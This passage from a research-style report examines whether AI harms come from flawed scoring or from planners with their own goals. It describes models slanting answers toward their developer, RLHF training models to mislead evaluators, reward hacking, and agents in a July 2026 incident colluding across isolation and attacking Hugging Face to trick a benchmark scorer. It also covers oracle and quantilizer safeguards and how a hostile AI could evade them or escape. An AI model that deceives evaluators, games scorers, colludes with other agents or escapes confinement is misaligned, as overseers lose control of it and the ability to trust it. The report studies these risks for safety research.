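These results are hard to interpret because a model's own answers might be better than its rivals', in which case a fair judge would also choose them. *Breaking the Mirror* therefore uses the verdicts of models that wrote neither answer to separate bias from justified choice. A model might also just like a familiar style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses data on how models choose between texts from different sources and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. As its title suggests, models may share a taste for model-written text in general.

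*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments in which the researchers sometimes told a model its true identity and sometimes a false one. The model favoured whichever identity it had been given. Writing style cannot explain this, since the model's style presumably stayed the same. But the result is also odd for a planner that protects its own future, because the model would favour a rival if told that it was that rival. It may have been mistaken about its own interests. A simpler explanation is that people usually speak well of themselves, and the model had learned to do the same in whatever role it was playing.

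Betley and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, because their experiments cover four of the five forms of slant. In one experiment, a user considering investing in an AI company asked for the probability that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The researchers varied only the company's name and the wording, and collected 1,000 answers for each combination. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 3.2 for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias overall, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.

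A model could reasonably have taken this as a question about the company itself. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which the user quoted a tweet that criticized language models and tagged an AI company. The user then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with such models. The tag should have made no difference, but Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3 points higher when the tag named Anthropic.

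A test about careers showed both omission and framing. The user had an interesting job at one company and an offer of better-paid but duller work at another, and asked for research papers on how much an interesting job matters. One well-known paper argues that people can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which makes the offer look better. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user already worked there and was thinking of leaving. Its summaries of the paper also supported taking the offer more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic. A user who checked the references would find that the paper exists and roughly matches the model's description.

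The researchers asked models to choose at random between equally good options and found a preference in the models' choices. In the test scenario, a group of friends could not decide between two weekend activities and wanted an outsider to settle it. Each model had rated 100 activities in a separate conversation by how much it liked them. The correlation between these ratings and how often GPT-5.5 chose each activity was 0.82. Giving the model a clock, whose digits it could have used as random numbers, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Two of the Claude models showed no bias on this task when they reasoned at length.

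In an exploratory experiment, each model had to send a small sum in Bitcoin to a named recipient, but the payment tool always returned an error. The researchers counted how many times the model tried before giving up. Models tried more often for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user who saw only the final message would learn that the payment had failed, but might not realise that the model would have tried harder for someone else.

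In most of these experiments, the answer does not clearly achieve anything for the model. A slightly lower estimate of the chance of a crash might come from warm associations with the name Anthropic rather than from pursuing a goal. The researchers' most artificial test is more informative because the answer has a direct consequence. A user asks for an estimate, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and says that because of a bet, they will give money to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain number and to a bad one if it isn't. In other runs, the researchers swap the two causes.

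The threshold was the median of the estimates the model gave when there was no bet, so a model unaffected by the bet would have given an estimate that helped the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions several times until it reached 36 million. Across these experiments, models often didn't disclose that their preferences had influenced the answer, and some claimed to be impartial.

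This nearly fits the definition of a planner with its own goals, since the model's answer depended on what that answer would cause. The goal was harmless, and the user probably shared it. To check whether the models were merely trying to please the user, the researchers ran a version in which the estimate decided whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models leaned towards letting the user choose, but less strongly than they had leaned towards the good cause.

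Betley and colleagues suggest that the bias may be an unintended result of otherwise sensible training. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests and to care about the effects of their actions, and this concern may carry over into questions where the user only wants an accurate number. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written constitution that discusses the company's mission, although the constitution says that Claude should not favour Anthropic's interests when advising users. The distinction between planted slant and slant that arose in training is therefore not always clear, because a developer may deliberately train a preference into a model without intending it to affect the answers.

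The researchers are cautious about generalizing from these results. They developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse relative to the other models. A model that shows no bias may be keeping its preferences from affecting its output, or it may have no preference about which company or cause does well. Many of the effects were small, the tests did not involve high stakes, and newer models were generally less biased than older ones.

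In exploratory experiments, the researchers also looked for a more worrying kind of slant, in which models hold back on tests of dangerous capabilities because of their values. They found no such effect in current models, though a few exploratory attempts cannot rule it out. But the tests that did find slant involved giraffes, job offers and weekend plans, and no model in those tests built a hidden harm into a plan.

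## Cases in which the two sources are hard to tell apart

A model that skews its estimate of the number of spots on all giraffes to help a good cause seems to have a goal, but training could have produced the same habit in a model without one if people had given higher ratings to answers that did some good. The two sources are also hard to tell apart when training produces a planner that runs its own search, when a plan contains a program that pursues a goal, and when a model imitates an author who has goals.

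### When the criterion is approval

Suppose the hospital stops ranking plans by projected spending and ranks them by how likely the finance director is to approve them. The director would reject a plan that openly closes the dialysis unit, but a plan that mentions the closure only in an appendix might rank highly. The search keeps persuasive plans because they score well, just as it used to keep cheap ones, without aiming to persuade anyone.

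Developers of language models often use a criterion of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly with a reward model based on people's judgements. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at looking right.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one copy with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on ChatbotArena, a site where users compare answers from two models. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers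 rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The results of these tests matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten, and the researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

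| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely made the answers more correct. In the first row, evaluators did worse than they would have by choosing between the two answers at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the model presented its wrong answers.

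Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the programmers evaluating them relied more on running their own tests. The programs often passed all of these tests, which the model had never seen in training. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The earlier program passed 58.3% but did not fool the evaluator. The evaluators' errors were not due to lack of effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

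The most useful result for separating the two sources comes from a control experiment in which Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the training score. The model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed score caused the persuasion.

The experiment reveals less about what happens inside the trained model. The researchers tried a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and a similar probe had spotted that code almost perfectly. On the model trained for approval, the probe did no better than guessing. The model may have had no internal sign of deception, or the probe may have been measuring the wrong sign. In either case, an auditing method that works on slant planted by experimenters may fail on persuasion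 produced by ordinary training.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and belong to an earlier generation, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Evaluators might also have found many of the errors if they had been given several hours. But anyone who has to select a plan without enough time to check it faces the same problem.

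### Training as a search over planners

In the approval example, training changes which answers a model gives, but it can also change what kind of system produces them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that a learning algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. The network it finds usually is not an optimiser. For example, training searches for an image classifier with a low error rate, but the classifier does not search for anything when it labels a photograph.

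Training might produce a network that runs its own search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the learning algorithm that trains it the base optimizer. The paper covers when training would produce a mesa-optimizer and what objective the mesa-optimizer would then have. It calls the second problem inner alignment.

The base optimizer is an indifferent search in this report's sense, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* warns that its safety properties may not transfer to the network it trains. Three networks could write the same cost-cutting plan for every training example, each for a different reason. One ranks plans by how much they save. Another follows rules of thumb that it picked up from examples. The third aims to stay in use, and writes good plans because developers keep networks that do. All three would get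 the same training score, so which one the developers end up with depends on which is easiest for training to reach.

Evolution is an indifferent search that produced planners with their own goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* notes that mammals evolved to care about raising children, which helped to spread their genes in the conditions they lived in. They could not have evolved the goal of spreading as many genes as possible, because they knew nothing about genes. Their goals were therefore different from the score. This shows that an indifferent search can produce planners with goals, but not that it is likely to when developers train a network on human text.

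Readers of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo discussed why a network might learn skills more reliably than good values. One reader argued that if developers reward both while they can still understand the answers, both should carry over to harder problems. This reader added that people pick up values from their surroundings as easily as knowledge. Another replied that almost any complicated long-term reward favours competence, whereas very few favour good values. The first reader then moved towards this view, and suggested that imperfect rewards may teach values that work while the learner is weak compared with its teachers but fail once it becomes powerful.

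Reward hacking can make the two sources hard to tell apart. A network rewarded in training for exploiting faulty tests might learn only that certain tricks work on certain tests. It could also learn to put high scores above instructions wherever its behaviour is scored. Or it could acquire aims that lead it to work against people even where its behaviour isn't scored. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations. All three lessons would earn the same reward on the faulty tests, so researchers can tell them apart only by watching the network in situations that have no test to exploit.

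### A plan that contains a planner

A search with no goals can also produce a plan that is itself goal-directed. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story in which a user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short script. The script would query the same model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run whatever code came back.

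The model can write this without an aim of its own. It needs only the information that language models can produce simple programs and that trying many ideas might work. It even has to make up the command for calling itself, because it has no information about how people run it.

The user in the story reads the script and decides not to run it. The essay considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst version, the many copies of the model are poorly coordinated, and one call to the model writes code to organise them. Later calls improve that code until the whole collection of programs pursues paperclips far more effectively than any single call could. The collection then has the goal, although no single call to the model had acquired it in training.

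The essay concedes that the model in this story is in one respect safer than a planner with its own goals, because nothing pressed the user to run the script. A planner that wanted its program to run would have had a reason to make it look harmless or to argue for it. The person reading the plan therefore has a fair chance of stopping the model's program, but a worse chance of stopping such a planner's. This advantage disappears once someone runs the script, because the program may have its own reasons to avoid interruption.

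The story is fiction, and its author decided that each step would succeed. The first step is easy to believe, since a script like this needs only a few lines. The later organisation of the copies is much more speculative.

### Predicting an author who has goals

The model in the paperclip story also wrote the script partly because it was imitating a smart, helpful assistant, who would have known that such a tool existed. A predictor, which is a model that produces the text most likely to follow its input, can reproduce the slant of whoever would have written that text.

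Suppose that software vendors wrote one in 100 of the hospital savings plans in a predictor's training data, and designed those plans to make hospitals dependent on their products. An accurate predictor would write a vendor's plan about 1% of the time. If the director's request happened to include a phrase that is 50 times as common in vendors' plans as in others, the odds of a vendor's plan would rise to 50 to 99, a probability of about one in three.

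Selecting from many plans can increase the danger. If the hospital draws 100 plans using an ordinary request, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a vendor's plan. Vendors write to win contracts, so that plan may well be the most persuasive of the 100. If the hospital ranks plans by the director's approval, it could choose the vendor's plan most of the time, even though neither the predictor nor the search has the goal of selling software. The plan may also look like the work of a scheming planner, with each detail supporting the others, because it imitates plans written by people with a purpose.

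A reader of the debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo proposed using this on purpose, by giving a future language model the title page of an AI safety textbook, written by Yudkowsky and dated 2067, and asking it to continue. The reader thought the result could be very valuable and was unlikely to contain anything that could destroy the world, but saw danger in a prompt that introduced the output of a superintelligence working for human happiness. Another reader replied that some prompts are obviously safe, but the hard part is showing that no prompt is unsafe. A model able to write that textbook might already be dangerous if given a different title page.

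The predictor's danger therefore depends partly on whom it imitates and partly on how well it predicts. A poor imitation of a superintelligence is just science fiction, but to imitate one very accurately, the predictor would have to work out what such a mind would plan, which is much the same as planning.

### Does it matter what does the steering?

Some researchers think these cases are hard to classify because the classification matters less than it seems to. A reader of the debate distinguished outcome pumps, which reliably bring about narrow outcomes, from consequentialists, which do so by predicting and comparing outcomes internally. Yudkowsky wrote, "Understand the work before understanding the engines", and advised forgetting about consequentialists at first and thinking about powerful outcome pumps.

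Yudkowsky argues that a very difficult result requires something to steer towards it, and that most of the danger comes from that steering, whatever does it. He accepts that what does the steering can affect the outcome. People often tell him that some brilliant human did similar work without becoming dangerous. He replies that explaining why would require studying that person's mind and circumstances, and he does not expect more general systems to turn out the same way. When Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems is safer than achieving outcomes in the world, Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world.

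Ngo thinks the source of a plan matters because he expects AI systems to surpass people at intellectual work while the systems still have little agency. Developers could then use them for AI safety research before more dangerous systems arrived. Another reader agreed that acting in the world takes skill at overcoming obstacles to a goal, but doubted that designing a mechanism to a specification takes the same skill.

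Yudkowsky said it would change his mind, and teach him something new and exciting about intelligence, if someone showed him that problems he regarded as searches for high-scoring results were not searches. The automated systems described earlier do not show this, since AlphaEvolve made its mathematical discoveries by searching very hard. They give Ngo some support, because a search that strong did useful work without harming anyone. But it searched for mathematical objects, and the dispute is about plans that could include almost any action.

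The two men are partly answering different questions. A person deciding whether to carry out a plan without reading it should follow Yudkowsky's view, because a plan selected only for success can be deadly whatever produced it. But the plan's source matters a great deal to someone choosing a safeguard. In the earlier example of a million plans, better inspection greatly reduced the risk from an indifferent search but did nothing to stop a hostile planner.

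### Two accidents and a badly posed question

In a further exchange among the debate's readers, one did not see why it would be unsafe to ask an AI only for plans that would succeed if people carried them out. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, considered a single request, for a plan to build nanobots (microscopic robots), and described two kinds of accident it could lead to.

In the first accident, the AI hands over a trap that looks like a nanobot plan. Byrnes argued that to rule this out, people would need to be confident that the AI was actually trying to make a nanobot plan, which he regards as the whole problem of alignment. They could instead try to understand the plan completely, but he doubted they could be sure of recognising a trap. In the second accident, the AI breaks out of confinement while still working, so the harm happens before anyone has a plan to read.

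Wentworth replied that a case like his fusion generator is more central than either of these. He thinks the main difficulty is posing the problem so that it captures what people want, rather than getting the AI to do what they asked.

An indifferent search could cause both accidents Byrnes describes, even though they sound like the work of a planner with its own goals. A search for plans that win approval can return one that looks right but does something else. A search that can act while it runs can do damage before it returns anything, as GenProg did when it deleted the files containing the correct answers. A planner with its own goals would make both accidents more likely, because it could try to cause them.

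Wentworth is right that a badly posed question is dangerous with either kind of planner. But whether such questions are the most likely cause of a disaster depends on how often training produces planners with their own goals, and on whether those planners can recognise when a trap would work.

### Three tests for separating the sources

Since the text of a plan seldom identifies its source, an investigator has to change something and see whether the plans change with it.

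The most direct test is to change the criterion. If the hospital added patients' health to the score, any harm that came from the old score should shrink, whereas a planner with its own goals would still favor them wherever several plans scored equally well. With a trained model, the result depends on whether the investigator changes the request or the training score. Asking the model from the RLHF experiment for accuracy might make little difference, because it learned its persuasive style during training. The researchers got a different result by changing the training score, but retraining can also change a model's goals, so a slant that disappears after retraining could have come from either source.

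An investigator can also change only who benefits from the request. Betley and colleagues did this when they swapped the good and bad causes in the giraffe bet. A search that ranks plans only by cost should return the same plan whichever company supplies the software. If the plan changes whenever the planner's own developer is the supplier, something other than cost is influencing the choice. This need not be a goal, because a search for approval would also favour a supplier the director liked. A predictor might favour whichever company its imagined author worked for, and some models have favoured a rival when told they were that rival.

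The remaining test is whether the preference for plans that increase dependence on the planner persists across unrelated requests. A planner that wants to stay in use should favour such plans for staff rotas, catering contracts and emergencies alike. An investigator could offer it pairs of equally good plans, one of which increases dependence. With 10 pairs, a planner with no preference would choose that plan at least 8 times in about one trial in 18, so this result proves little. With 40 pairs, it would choose that plan at least 32 times in only about one trial in 11,000, so a longer series can reveal a preference that 10 pairs would leave in doubt.

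However, persistence alone is not enough to show that a planner has its own goals, because a model that learned to sound confident will sound confident about everything. The investigator needs to find different behaviour on different tasks that serves the same end, such as detailed advice on one task and vague advice on another when both leave the hospital more dependent. The table gives the results each source should produce if it acts alone.

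| Source of the tilt | Correct the criterion in the request | Change who benefits | Compare unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a high score | The tilt shrinks | No change, unless the score depends on who benefits | Faults vary with the score |
| Habits from training for approval | Little change without retraining | Little change, unless raters had favourites | The same persuasive style appears |
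| Prediction of a goal-directed author | Changes if the new request suggests a different author | Follows the author's interests | Varies with the author |
| Planner with its own goals | The tilt survives among equally good plans | Follows the planner's interests | Different behaviour serves the same end |

A capable planner could recognise the tests and behave well during them, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one, particularly if the investigator uses ordinary requests that don't look like tests.

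### What OpenAI's agents were after in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave large numbers of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents could carry out plans as well as propose them, so their plans could cause harm without first being chosen by a selector. The attack resembled the second of Byrnes's accidents, in which the damage happens while the machine is still working.

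An early account, in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

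Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of about 30% to 40% of its target programs. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using any other method.

The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

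- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts;
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally; and
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

About 60% of the agents acted mainly to get information about the scorer, and about 30% to get solutions or records. These figures come from an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which sorted the agents' motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely. About 5% of the agents involved were instances of the same model, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them.

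The agents planned around a check that the scorer did not actually make, which suggests that this was more than an indifferent search. Selection can favour behaviour only through scores that it actually assigns. The agents had an idea of what would count as success and reasoned about how to achieve it. Their instructions restricted them to the permitted method, so this aim differed from what the user asked for.

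Whether the aim went beyond the score is harder to determine, but on the first test, the available evidence suggests that it did not. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and one leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack after finding nothing in it that would help with the tasks. The agents planned extensively to deceive the scorer but only rarely seemed to think about deceiving people. A planner seeking lasting power would have had good reason to hide from the people who could shut it down.

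The evidence is less clear when the beneficiary changes, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. But many of these agents already expected to fail or had almost used up their budgets, so they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the habit. To distinguish loyalty to other agents from a habit of teamwork, researchers would have to offer the agents a chance to help a person, or a rival company's model, at the same risk to their own tasks.

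The third test is almost entirely missing. OpenAI has described similar use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, but that work was also scored. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and how training had produced it. METR had raised both questions in an earlier post, which called for independent investigations of the motives behind such incidents and where they come from.

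An informative experiment would give the same model solvable tasks, impossible tasks and ordinary requests with no scorer, and compare how often it broke its instructions. If it broke them only when there was a scorer, the criterion and the training behind it would be the most likely causes. The investigators could not run this experiment on the model responsible for about 95% of the activity because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

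## Safeguards that change how plans are generated

People may never find out whether a harmful plan came from an indifferent search or from a planner with its own goals, but they can still change how the planner produces its plans. Such safeguards can be assessed by whether they change which plans score best and whether they reduce the planner's reason, or its freedom, to favour its own ends. Improving the score or weakening the search can make an indifferent search safer, but a planner with its own goals can still favour them when choosing among the high-scoring plans.

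### Fuller criteria and side-effect penalties

The simplest change is to add what the criterion left out. If the hospital counted every patient who would lose treatment, the plan to close the dialysis unit would rank lower. But like other patches, this one covers only harms that somebody has already imagined.

A side-effect penalty charges a plan for changing things in general, so nobody has to say in advance which changes would be bad:

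score = savings − λ × (how much the plan changes everything else)

The constant λ sets how heavily the score penalizes change. Suppose the hospital tracks 2,000 quantities, such as the length of each waiting list and the number of patients at each clinic. The penalty is the number of these quantities that a plan would change by more than 5%, compared with having no plan. Closing the dialysis unit would save $100 million and change 60 quantities by that much, while pooling purchasing would save $70 million and change 15. The table gives each plan's score in millions of dollars.

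| Charge for each quantity moved | Dialysis closure | Pooled purchasing | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| $0.5 million | 70 | 62.5 | 0 |
| $1 million | 40 | 55 | 0 |
| $5 million | −200 | −5 | 0 |

At $1 million, the penalty rules out the closure even though nobody mentioned dialysis. At $0.5 million it is too low to prevent the closure, and at $5 million the best option is to do nothing. Nobody knows the right price beforehand, but the hospital could start high and lower it until a useful plan appears.

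The penalty treats good and bad changes alike, so a plan for pooled purchasing would be penalized if it happened to shorten a waiting list. The penalty also depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. The design in Wentworth's fusion generator story changes nothing until strangers build it, so a forecast for the first month would miss the bombs.

This penalty does less against a planner with its own goals. For example, moving the rotas onto software that only the planner can run might leave every clinic and waiting list unchanged. The hospital could also penalize the loss of options, such as the ability to go back to manual rotas, so that plans that make it dependent on the planner score worse. But the planner could still choose among plans with equal scores, and if the hospital used the planner's own forecasts to calculate the penalty, the planner could understate the changes it preferred.

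### Penalties for unusual answers

Developers of language models often penalize a different kind of change, the shift in a model's answers away from those it would ordinarily give. They subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, the measure used earlier for best-of-n selection. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking. It also cites evidence that using several reward models together reduces the problem, presumably because an answer that exploits a fault in one is less likely to score highly on the others.

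*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers each answer's score according to how atypical the answer is, because a reward model may be accurate only on typical answers. An atypical answer can be chosen only if its estimated reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

Both methods suit an indifferent search, whose worst results tend to be highly unusual answers that the reward model scores incorrectly. They offer little protection against slant, since a slanted plan can be as ordinary as a hospital signing a software contract.

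### Quantilization

Quantilization limits how strongly the search optimizes the score, without changing the score itself. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the method in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. The base distribution might be the plans that people would write.

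Picking from the top fraction q of plans makes any given plan at most 1/q times as likely as before, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q. If one base plan in a million would cause a disaster and q is 0.01, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. The risk reaches that figure only if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%.

The guarantee depends on harmful plans being rare in the base distribution. If a planner with its own goals supplies the plans and half of them are harmful, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.5 × 100 = 50 on the probability of a harmful plan. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out.

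Risks also add up across plans. A hospital that used 1,000 plans, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, would have an almost 10% chance of at least one disaster. Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. On all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the score exploited it, and quantilizers did better than those agents at what the designer wanted. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one task, making a simulated robot hop forward, and only with q at 0.01. On the other two tasks, quantilizers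 did somewhat worse than imitation.

### The counterfactual oracle

Other safeguards are meant to remove a planner's reason to slant its answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke start from a worst case, in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Release would bring it more reward than anything else, so if people simply read its answers, it will choose one that gets it released.

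An oracle that cannot escape may still have an incentive to influence events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may answer with a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if it forecasts a shortage of surgical gloves, every ward might start hoarding them, causing the shortage. People who ask about future risks usually want predictions that help them prevent those risks.

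A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. The oracle writes an answer to a question about the future.
2. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

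Armstrong and O'Rorke write the reward as:

R = I × S(F, o)

F is the true value of whatever the question asks about, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², so the oracle gets the best expected score by stating the value it expects. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is the value of F that the oracle expects if nobody reads its prediction. An answer that people read gets a reward of zero, even if it persuades them to release the oracle.

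*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of what affects what. The actual world, in which people read the answer, no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the machine uses for planning.

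To illustrate how a prediction can change the outcome when people read it, Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the profits were fixed numbers from 0 to 25. When people did see it, a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for the others. It had learned to predict profits without its own influence, so when people saw its predictions, the actual profits were 30% higher than predicted.

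This design is better suited to forecasts than to plans. Armstrong and O'Rorke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when an erasure happens. Likewise, if the hospital's director asked how much the hospital would spend under a given plan, the hospital would have to carry out that plan after an erasure, without having seen the forecast. The director also couldn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

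The oracle also answers only the question it gets. It could correctly forecast that closing the dialysis unit would bring spending down to $400 million, and a search that ranked plans by such forecasts would still rank the closure first. The argument for safety assumes that the oracle's goal is to get reward. If training has given it a different goal, it may pursue that goal through the answers that people read.

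### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design limits what the oracle can transmit. People list answers that they think could not lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. To allow more general answers, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and accept only messages shorter than that.

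The reward must also depend only on the current answer. An oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions could give answers that were safe individually but dangerous together.

People always read this oracle's answers, so a self-fulfilling prediction is still possible. If the oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

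They also suggest comparing an answer with a random alternative when there is nothing obvious to compare it with. Someone who asks which research project will succeed could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. The hospital could test rota systems on two wards in the same way.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not stop it from slanting its choice. An oracle that chooses one of 1,024 answers transmits 10 bits, and if several answers meet the criterion, it can choose among them to serve its own ends. It loses that freedom if only one answer is acceptable and people can check it.

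| Acceptable answers among 1,024 | Bits fixed by the criterion | Bits left for slant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Splitting the answer between several oracles can fail too. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles. This works if they can verify the first half before running the second oracle, but if they can check only the combined answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

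An indifferent search could still do harm with a list this short. Closing the dialysis unit might be one of the allowed answers, and if answers are judged on spending alone, it may be the only acceptable one.

### Questions with only one acceptable answer

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) asks how people could get useful answers from a machine that is openly hostile. In his story, a genie far more intelligent than all human scientists wants to destroy civilisation. The genie is trapped in a bottle and wants to survive even more than it wants to do harm. Its owner promises to free it into another world if it solves a problem and to destroy it if it doesn't. The owner can also summon as many new genies as the scheme needs.

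Suppose the owner wants a proof of a theorem. Reading a proof the genie chose would be dangerous, because even a valid proof could contain a message designed to manipulate the reader. The owner therefore sends the proof to an automatic checker, which reports only whether it is valid. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't send a signal through the report's timing either.

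The owner can reconstruct a whole proof from a series of yes-or-no reports. The owner asks one genie after another for a proof of length one, length two and so on, until one succeeds. The owner then asks new genies for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or with 1, and continues one digit at a time. Each genie faces destruction for a "no" and can't fake a "yes", because the checker needs a real proof. If every genie does its best, no genie chooses the final proof, because the owner ends up with the first one, in alphabetical order, of the shortest length any genie could find.

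A faster version adds random conditions, each satisfied by about half of all possible proofs. If 1,024 proofs exist, ten conditions leave about one. The last genie can then safely send its entire message, since only one message will pass. Christiano estimated that about 80 questions would be enough for a proof a trillion characters long.

Christiano later added a note that the scheme does not work at all. One objection was that the genies could coordinate without communicating. Each could work out that the others were reasoning in the same way, and all could pretend to fail until the only proof left contained a harmful message. Christiano at first replied that no genie would sacrifice itself for the others, but later accepted that he couldn't prove this about a rational agent.

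The arithmetic about bits still holds for a question that has only one acceptable answer from the start, because the planner can only give that answer or stay silent. The objection applies when people rely on planners to narrow many answers down to one. Silence is also hard to interpret. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a similar checker and notes that without a positive report, nobody can tell whether no solution exists or the AI failed to provide one.

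An answer can be harmful even when the planner has no influence over it. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. If so, a method that removed the genie's choice would still return a deadly cure, much as Wentworth's imagined list of cancer plans would. A hospital would also struggle to use the method, because no automatic checker can confirm that a cost-cutting plan is sound.

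### Adding a random condition

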